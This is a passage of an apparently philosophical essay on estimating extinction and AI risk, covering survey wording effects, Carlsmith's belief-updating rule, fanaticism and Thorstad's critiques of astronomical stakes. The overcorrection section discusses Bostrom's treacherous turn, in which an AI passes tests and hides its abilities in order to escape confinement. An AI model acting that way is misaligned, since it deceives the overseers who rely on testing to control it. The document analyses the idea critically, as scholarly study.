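The wording of a question can affect people's estimates of the chance of human extinction far more than unit asking affects donations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages.

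In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including several very small ones, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance that a person will be killed by lightning during their lifetime and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

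The follow-up added the examples and replaced percentages with odds at the same time. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader attributes the result to the odds, since people usually hear odds for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for events that could easily go either way, such as elections. Another reader suspects that the examples had more effect, and suggests a test that could separate the two explanations, in which people see the rare examples in percentages and more common ones, such as rolling a five, in odds.

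Neither median clearly shows what people believed. In both versions, the median for extinction by AI was lower than the median for extinction from any cause, as it should be, so checking for consistency doesn't favour either version. Some people who chose 5% may only have wanted a number that sounded small. But an estimate of 1 in 15 million means humanity is less likely to die out by 2100 than a random newborn is to become president, and people who noticed this might want to change their answer. A sensible procedure is to ask for the probability both ways, convert the answers to the same units and let the person choose between them.

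One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, guessed that the wording would affect tournament participants less, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect would matter. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. If a change of wording lowered the experts' estimate only a thousandfold, it would fall to 0.006%.

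Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

Forecasters can also check whether their estimates respond to the length of the period. If the risk each year is r, and it stays the same, the risk over n years is

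1 − (1 − r)^n

If the risk is the same every year, a 5% risk over 77 years corresponds to about 0.07% a year, or 0.7% over ten years. Someone who gives 5% for both ten years and 77 may have ignored the length of the period. They may also believe that nearly all the danger will come in the next ten years, which is reasonable if they have grounds for it.

### Comparing present worry with future worry

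In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that impressive new AI systems made him more worried even when he had expected them to be that good. Abilities he had expected should have added little to his worry. He suggests asking how worried you expect to be when you meet a much more capable system, then checking whether your present estimate already takes that into account.

His example concerns GPT-6, which was then a future model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their present estimate should then be

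0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But while GPT-6 is still far away, the same person might say 10% without working through the possibilities. Even if they work through them, they may imagine the system too vaguely to feel any alarm. If they assume that a scary GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, they will estimate 18% now, and they will be shocked when they see the system and their estimate rises to 50%.

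Carlsmith doesn't think it is always a mistake to predict which way a belief will change. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel out.

The same reasoning limits how likely a probability estimate should be to rise by a large factor. Suppose someone gives an event a probability of p and expects to revise it sensibly as they learn more. The average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal p, because otherwise they should change their estimate now.

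Let q be the chance that their estimate will ever reach k times p. If it does, record it at that moment. If it never does, record the final estimate, which can't be below zero. The average of the recorded estimates is therefore at least q × kp. Since the average must equal p,

q × kp ≤ p

and so q can be at most 1/k. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should think there is at most a 50% chance that they will ever put it at 2%, and at most a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 10%.

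Carlsmith applied this kind of reasoning to his own forecast. His 2021 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. If there was no danger without such AI, the risk once it existed was 5/65, or about 8%. But when Carlsmith imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more worried than that. He soon more than doubled his 5%, although by the rule he should have given that change less than a 50% chance. He allows that new evidence might have justified the increase, but suspects that his first number was wrong.

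The rule is also a reason to question the very low estimates in the public survey. Someone who gives a 1 in 30 million chance of extinction by AI should think there is at most a 1 in 300,000 chance that they will ever raise it to 1%, which is as unlikely as being killed by lightning. If they can easily imagine a frightening demonstration or a good argument that would persuade them, their estimate is too low by their own standards. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 10% chance that they will ever give humanity a 10% chance of survival.

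Passing this test doesn't make a forecast accurate, because one person could consistently put the risk at 0.1% and another at 90%. The test also relies on people giving sensible probabilities for their own future opinions, and the wording of a question could distort those probabilities too.

Carlsmith gives a sillier example of the problem. A person pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato says 1 in 10^50, then changes it to 1 in 10^40. By the rule, there was at most a 1 in 10 billion chance that their estimate would rise that far, yet they have learned nothing new. They never had a precise probability in mind, so it would be a mistake to stick to the first number for the sake of consistency.

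People can also expect to become more worried without having made a mistake. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, they have a 10% chance of dying, so their risk is now 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely to arrive but will probably be safe should expect to worry a little more as it gets closer. If their estimate jumps to 50%, they have either learned something surprising or underestimated the danger before.

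### Whether to change the gut

Carlsmith's test works only if people trust their later reaction more than their present one. He usually trusts his later reaction more, because his future self will know more. But someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. People using the test therefore need a reason to think that seeing the system will inform them instead of merely frightening them.

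Carlsmith once thought that if he didn't feel his worry about AI in his gut, his explicit reasoning might be wrong. He now gives this less weight, because people can feel calm about things they know will happen. Nearly everyone knows they will die, but a diagnosis can still come as a shock. Soldiers may expect a war to be terrible and still be unprepared for it.

He still thinks people should listen to their gut. If they say they believe something but don't feel or act as though they do, they should stop and ask why. Being told to ignore the gut can also be a warning sign, since someone may be trying to get past a useful defence. If people eventually meet a very capable AI and find it less frightening than they expected, he thinks this should count as evidence too.

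Trying to feel a frightening belief more strongly can be harmful. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, written in response to Carlsmith, describes what happened when its writer came to feel the reality of their own death and the danger from AI. The writer became depressed, lost motivation, thought less clearly and put off their exams. They also examined their beliefs about AI more closely, but decided that this small benefit didn't justify the harm.

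The writer says other people might react differently, because the writer had a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time. The writer was also already good at acting on beliefs they didn't feel, so they had less to gain. Carlsmith replied that how to handle such feelings and how much evidence they provide are separate questions, and that both matter. Someone can use his test by writing down what they expect to believe later and doing the arithmetic, without trying to frighten themselves.

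### Using guesses and feedback on the two examples

Of these techniques, making a guess and then checking it has the best experimental support, because it was associated with better answers to questions with known answers. Unit asking raised donations but did not reliably make them more sensitive to the size of the problem. Carlsmith's rule is supported by a proof, but not by evidence that people who use it forecast better.

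For Example 2, a person could draw a series of metre-long lines, each covering more generations than the last. On each new line, they would guess where the previous one would end, then calculate the answer. The first line covers ten generations of 8 billion people, beginning with the people alive today, so each generation gets 10 centimetres. The second covers 1,000 generations, and the first line takes up one centimetre of it. The third covers 100,000 generations, and the second line also takes up one centimetre. The last covers the 1.25 million generations in Bostrom's conservative estimate. The third line takes up 8 centimetres of it, while everyone alive today takes up less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

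The person can then ask again whether losing the whole line would be only somewhat worse than losing most of that first tiny part. They may still say yes, perhaps because they think people who never exist lose nothing. But their answer is less likely to come from picturing a future only a few times larger than the present.

For Example 1, the same exercise can show how much time an AI would have to think. At 100 times human speed, one copy gets 800 hours of thought during an operator's eight-hour shift. If a metre-long line represents those 800 hours, the shift takes up one centimetre. If the line represents the combined thinking time of 1,000 copies, the shift takes up a hundredth of a millimetre.

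These lines don't show who would win. A person could practise judging this by predicting the results of contests between unequal opponents, such as Leela's games without a rook or attempts by AIs to escape from a sealed test system, and then looking up what happened. If they kept underestimating the stronger side, they would have a reason to be less confident in Example 1. But the results can correct guesses only about systems that researchers have already tested.

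For a more capable system, they could use Carlsmith's question instead. Suppose someone is 95% sure that people will always be able to stop a misbehaving AI. They also think there is a 60% chance that someone will build a superhuman agent, and they expect that, if they met it, they would be only 70% sure that people could stop it. Even if they were certain that people could stop anything less capable, their overall confidence should be

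0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100% = 82%

They should then lower their 95%, unless they think the agent is less likely to be built or that meeting it would frighten them more than the evidence justified.

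## Avoiding overcorrection

Someone who lowers their confidence in Example 1 because people are bad at judging superhuman agents can overcorrect and conclude that nobody can judge such agents at all. If that were true, nobody could learn anything by testing one, and no amount of good behaviour could make it safe to use.

### Distrust that rules out all evidence

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) compares this kind of distrust with a position in the philosophy of religion. Many atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow pointless suffering. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers unseen in a forest fire. Its suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't. Sceptical theists reject that last step. They say that human minds are too limited for us to conclude that God has no reasons just because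 we can't see any.

Critics of AI risk have suggested keeping an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied in 2014 that an unfriendly AI might behave well to get out, and reveal its goals only when people could no longer stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. The AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. Danaher points out that Bostrom and the sceptical theists both deny that people can infer a vastly superior agent's intentions from what they observe.

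This reasoning creates a problem for sceptical theists. Suppose one of them finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If the suffering might serve some greater good that they can't see, it is unclear why they should call an ambulance. Similarly, the treacherous turn seems to make every AI suspect, including those already in use, because an AI that could hide its abilities might already exist. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson.

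Danaher considers two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. The first is that it's absurd to suspect that an AI that behaves well now will harm people later, and that Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea that leads to this suspicion. Engineers successfully rely on how a system has behaved in the past, and refusing to do so resembles Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The second is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, and that people should stop all AI research. Pointing to the benefits of AI wouldn't answer this, because a system that helps people now could still harm them later. Danaher adds that distrusting an AI may be more reasonable than distrusting God. God supposedly created everything, so the whole world is evidence of his intentions, whereas people would see the AI only in an artificial test.

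There is a middle position, because the value of a test depends on how likely an unfriendly AI would be to pass it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is unfriendly, and that a friendly one would pass 99% of the time. If an unfriendly one would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that it is unfriendly to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5%

If an unfriendly AI could hide its goals perfectly, it would pass the test as often as a friendly one, so a pass would leave the chance of danger at 20%. The treacherous turn is therefore a good reason to ignore test results only if the AI can recognise a test and conceal what it wants. Even then, a pass wouldn't be evidence of danger, and the 20% estimate would need other support.

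Someone who distrusts every judgement about superhuman agents can't make an exception for the judgement that they are dangerous. Bostrom supports that judgement by claiming that an AI with almost any goal would try to acquire resources, which is itself a judgement about how a superhuman agent would behave. Sceptical theists have a similar problem. Danaher cites Lovering's objection that their scepticism also undermines the arguments for God's existence, because those arguments rely on claims about what God would do.

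People can check whether their distrust has gone too far by asking what evidence would make them less worried. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief period between when an AI first thinks of deceiving people and when it hides the thought, so a record of the system's internal workings might count. If no evidence would make them less worried, their worry no longer depends on evidence about the AI.

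### Tiny chances of enormous gains

People who correct for scope insensitivity by multiplying can overcorrect. A project might have a 1 in 10 billion (10^-10) chance of saving 10^16 lives, the number in Bostrom's conservative estimate. Multiplying the two gives a million lives in expectation. By that standard, the project is better than one that is certain to save 900,000 people, even though the first project will almost certainly save no one.

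Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough gain or loss can outweigh any moderate one that is certain. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* states the view for gains. For any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. Wilkinson accepts that this is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

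One of his arguments, from Nicholas Beckstead, uses a long chain of gambles. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still. After about 23 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10 billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

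Wilkinson admits that people may be able to reject this argument without giving up much. The argument assumes that a large enough gain can always make up for the same proportional loss of probability. This resembles the fixed drop in welfare that Broome warned about in arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone could hold that some loss of probability is always worth accepting, but that acceptable losses shrink so quickly that the chance of success never falls below 1 in 1,000.

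His next argument is harder to avoid. Suppose a person escapes fanaticism by putting a limit on value, so that saving n lives has a value of

n/(n + 1,000,000)

which never reaches 1. They compare saving one life for certain with a 10% chance of saving 100, and find the gamble about ten times as good. If every number of lives is a million times larger, the certain option has a value of 0.5 and the gamble about 0.099, so their preference reverses. Wilkinson finds this implausible, because if every life counts equally, multiplying all the outcomes by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. The formula also builds in scope insensitivity. Its elasticity is almost 1 for a few lives but only about 10^-10 at 10^16 lives.

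A person could avoid such reversals by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. With a threshold of 1 in a million, they would prefer a 1 in a million chance of saving one life to a very slightly smaller chance of saving everyone who will ever live. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept the reversals or treat almost identical probabilities very differently, as in this example.

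### Lives that no choice can affect

Jeffrey Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) discusses an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas about distant galaxies. Suppose a lottery draw decides which of two projects would succeed. Project A would create a billion happy lives in 90% of cases, and Project B would create a thousand in the other 10%. Project A is clearly better.

Now suppose that, whichever project anyone chooses, a thousand happy people will exist in a distant galaxy if the draw is one that would make Project A succeed. If we count those people, Project B guarantees a thousand lives, while Project A gives a 90% chance of just over a billion and a 10% chance of none. Someone who prefers a guaranteed thousand to that gamble would have to switch to Project B because of people whom neither project affects. If they think the galaxy is irrelevant, they have to accept the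 gamble, and a long enough series of similar gambles leads to fanaticism.

Wilkinson makes a related argument about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone thinks a tiny chance of an enormous gain is no better than a certain modest gain. If they are uncertain enough about how much good there was in the Indus Valley, the gamble can become the better choice overall. When the total amount of good could be almost anything, a modest gain hardly changes their chance of reaching any particular total, and a tiny chance of an enormous gain can change it more. But if they learned exactly how much good there had been, they would go back to thinking the gamble was no better, whatever the amount. Wilkinson thinks it would be irrational to choose the gamble while knowing this.

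Russell finds neither argument persuasive. The principle that people can ignore whatever their choices don't affect is attractive, but he shows that it can't always be true if only the number of happy lives matters. In one lottery, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery creates 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A worse lottery has the same probabilities but creates one fewer life for each outcome. If we can ignore what we don't affect, two copies of the better lottery must be better than two of the worse one.

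However, an extra coin can link the two worse lotteries so that one creates a single life and the other creates twice the better lottery's result, minus one. When the better lottery creates 8 lives, the worse pair creates 1 and 15, for a total of 16. Two copies of the better lottery that each create 8 lives also total 16. The totals match however the coins land, and each of the worse lotteries, taken alone, still has the right probabilities. So the principle implies that one total is better than an identical total.

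A weaker principle, limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids this contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But Russell asks why anyone should trust the weaker principle after the general one has failed. He also proves that the idea behind the Indus Valley argument contradicts fanaticism, assuming that an option with a better chance of doing well is always better.

Accepting fanaticism has strange consequences too. The expected number of lives in the better coin lottery is infinite, because each possible result adds one to it. Someone who maximises expected lives would therefore give up any result, however good, for another turn. Russell explains that fanaticism implies there are lotteries better than every prize they offer, even for people who don't maximise expected value. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent position is very strange.

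### Whether the intuition against fanaticism is a mistake about size

Wilkinson argues that the intuition against fanaticism deserves little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These errors resemble scope insensitivity, but they involve probabilities rather than numbers of lives.

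Scope insensitivity and the tendency to treat small probabilities as zero weaken the intuition against gambling on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs, but they don't show that the intuition is false. Treating a 1% chance as zero is clearly a mistake, but that doesn't mean treating a 1 in 10 billion chance as zero is one too. Wilkinson also notes that people greatly overestimate some small probabilities, which would make them too willing to gamble.

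People can test their reaction to a gamble with a 1 in 10 billion chance of success by raising the number of lives at stake from 10^12 to 10^16 and then 10^20. The expected number of lives saved rises from 100 to a million and then 10 billion. If they would still rather save 1,000 people for certain each time, they can ask whether they would give up those 1,000 people to save 10^20 lives for certain instead of 10^16. Refusing may mean that they are insensitive to the number or believe that value has a limit. If they would agree, they have responded to the number, and their objection is to the tiny chance.

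They may also doubt that anyone can know a chance is 1 in 10 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, asking the question differently lowered the median estimate of extinction risk 750,000-fold. An error of that size would reduce the project's million expected lives to about 1.3. Such errors matter for real decisions but don't affect Wilkinson's argument, because he assumes that people know the probabilities.

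Concern about extinction doesn't always depend on tiny probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% has an ordinary reason to want governments to reduce that risk. But the chance that one person's donation will prevent it may be tiny, so the donor might still have to decide whether to accept fanaticism.

### When one moral theory outweighs the rest

People who are unsure how much future lives matter can rank options by their average value across moral theories, giving more weight to theories that seem more likely to be true. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord find that the Total View, on which a world's value is the sum of the well-being in it, tends to determine this ranking when populations are large.

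In their example, humanity will last another million years, with 7 billion people a century. The present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If only people alive now count, this sacrifices the equivalent of 7 million lives and achieves nothing, because the example leaves out their own benefit from avoiding extinction. On the Total View, it also saves 700 million future lives in expectation, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. A person who has slightly over 1% confidence in the Total View, and the rest in the view that only present people count, should therefore accept the sacrifice. If the future held 10^16 lives, about 0.007% confidence would be enough.

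In Example 2, someone could be 95% sure that people who never exist lose nothing, and under this method they should still act almost as if future lives counted fully. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see this as a reason to reject the method. But following only the theory that seems most likely can also go badly wrong. A person who is 10% confident in their favourite theory, and less confident in each of the others, might choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

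The result also depends on how people compare value between theories. Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average well-being of 50 and sixteen with an average of 25. The larger group is better by 200 units on the Total View, while the smaller is better by 25 units on average well-being. A person with equal confidence in the two theories would choose the larger group if the units are the same size, but the smaller group if a unit of average well-being counts ten times as much. In the extinction example, the theories share a unit because both give the same value to helping someone alive now. Greaves and Ord say that a single theory is much less likely to determine the choice if people adjust the scales so that a similar amount is at stake under each theory.

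Large numbers can also be a reason to prefer a smaller future. If future lives would be mediocre, a critical-level theory on which a life improves the world only if its welfare is high could outweigh other moral theories and count against preventing extinction.

A person can check how far one theory controls a decision by working out the minimum confidence in it that would change their choice. A threshold of 1% may be reasonable for someone who is unsure about population ethics. If a confidence of one in a billion would be enough, they are relying on something very close to fanaticism.

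### Checking the size of the stakes

The estimated number of lives at stake may itself be wrong. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of the value of preventing extinction are often too high by many orders of magnitude. He accepts for the sake of argument that welfare can be summed across people.

According to Thorstad, one mistake is to treat the risk over the whole future as something people can reduce today. Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because 10^-8 times 10^16 is 10^8. But even a 10^-8 chance of surviving for a billion years requires the risk in each century to stay below about two in a million. Many of those most worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. This seemingly tiny reduction would therefore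 require a roughly 100,000-fold drop in the risk per century, and every later generation would have to keep it that low.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each century humanity survives has a value of v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

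fr × v/r = fv

Removing all of this century's risk adds the value of one century, however high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future to be saved. With 10 billion lives a century, reducing this century's risk by 1% of its present level would save 100 million lives in expectation. That is a huge benefit, but it doesn't depend on how many lives the Earth could support over a billion years.

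The model also partly supports Example 2. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. A person could then value every generation equally and still believe losing the future would be only a few times worse than losing everyone alive today.

The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its present level. In one of their models, this cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad puts the cost at $7,100 to $20,000 if the total extinction risk is 20% a century, because something else would probably kill the people saved from the biological threat. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the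 best global health charities.

The third is to assume that the population will stay as large as the Earth can support. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over 5 in 1965, and in many countries the figure is too low to maintain the population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if the average settles at 1.66. Thorstad accepts that such long projections are uncertain and that a population of digital minds might grow much faster than a human one.

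People who still believe in astronomical stakes can reply that the risk will fall sharply later. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis. If this century's risk is r and the risk in every later century is s, the gain becomes

fr × v/s

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 100,000 in each later century. Removing 1% of this century's risk adds 200v, compared with 0.01v if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain is still about 27v.

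Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. Every generation would have to make sacrifices for people it will never meet, and none could punish a later generation for being careless. But someone who gives the hypothesis only a 1% chance would still expect a gain of about 2v, roughly 200 times what they would expect if certain that risk will stay at 20%. Similarly, a 1% chance of 10^16 future lives and a 99% chance of 30 billion give an average of about 10^14 lives, over 3,000 times 30 billion. Thorstad's corrections therefore greatly reduce the stakes only for people who are nearly certain of them.

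Anyone who quotes a figure for the stakes should recalculate it without their most optimistic assumption. If the figure falls a thousandfold, they need to defend that assumption in particular. The calculation may also leave out other factors. Thorstad's three corrections all lower the figure, but a correction nobody has thought of could raise it.

### Applying the same standard to both sides

People who believe in astronomical stakes often dismiss opposing intuitions by saying that nobody can grasp the numbers involved. Their opponents can reply that nobody can grasp 10^16 lives or a 1 in 10 billion chance either. If reacting to an incomprehensible number makes a judgement unreliable, it does so whichever conclusion the judgement supports.

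Defenders of astronomical stakes can answer that they don't rely on intuitions about large numbers. They may find it as strange as anyone else does that everyone alive today could be a tiny part of what matters, and believe it only because of an argument. Even people who distrust intuitions about large numbers trust arithmetic, and multiplying 10^-10 by 10^16 doesn't require imagining either number.

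That answer only partly succeeds. Multiplying requires a moral premise, such as that the last of 10^16 lives adds as much value as the first. Small cases make this premise attractive, but they don't establish it for enormous populations. Wilkinson's chain of gambles also depends on direct reactions to huge numbers. Its second step compares a chance of saving ten billion lives with a slightly smaller chance of saving a number of lives that has ten billion zeros. Russell's coin lotteries show that a strong intuition favoring fanaticism can be false as a general rule.

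A fair test is to remove every premise that someone believes only because of how they react to a huge number, and see which arguments remain on each side. Opponents of Example 2 can still ask why the fortieth generation should matter less than the fourth. Its defenders can still argue that people who never exist lose nothing, and that a high risk in every century makes the future short. They can test the first claim by thinking about one couple deciding whether to have a child.

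Critics of fanaticism can no longer argue that it is simply absurd to choose a 1 in 10 billion chance over saving 900,000 people, but they can still object that nobody knows such a probability accurately. Its defenders can no longer rely on the chain of gambles. They can still appeal to the principle that multiplying every outcome by the same number shouldn't change a choice, although they have to extend it far beyond the cases anyone can check.

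The same standard applies to Example 1. If someone dismisses an engineer's confidence in the off switch because nobody has faced a superhuman agent, they should also dismiss a pessimist's certainty that such an agent would win, if that certainty is only a feeling. The engineer and the pessimist can still argue from what they know about copying, computing power and contests between unequal opponents.
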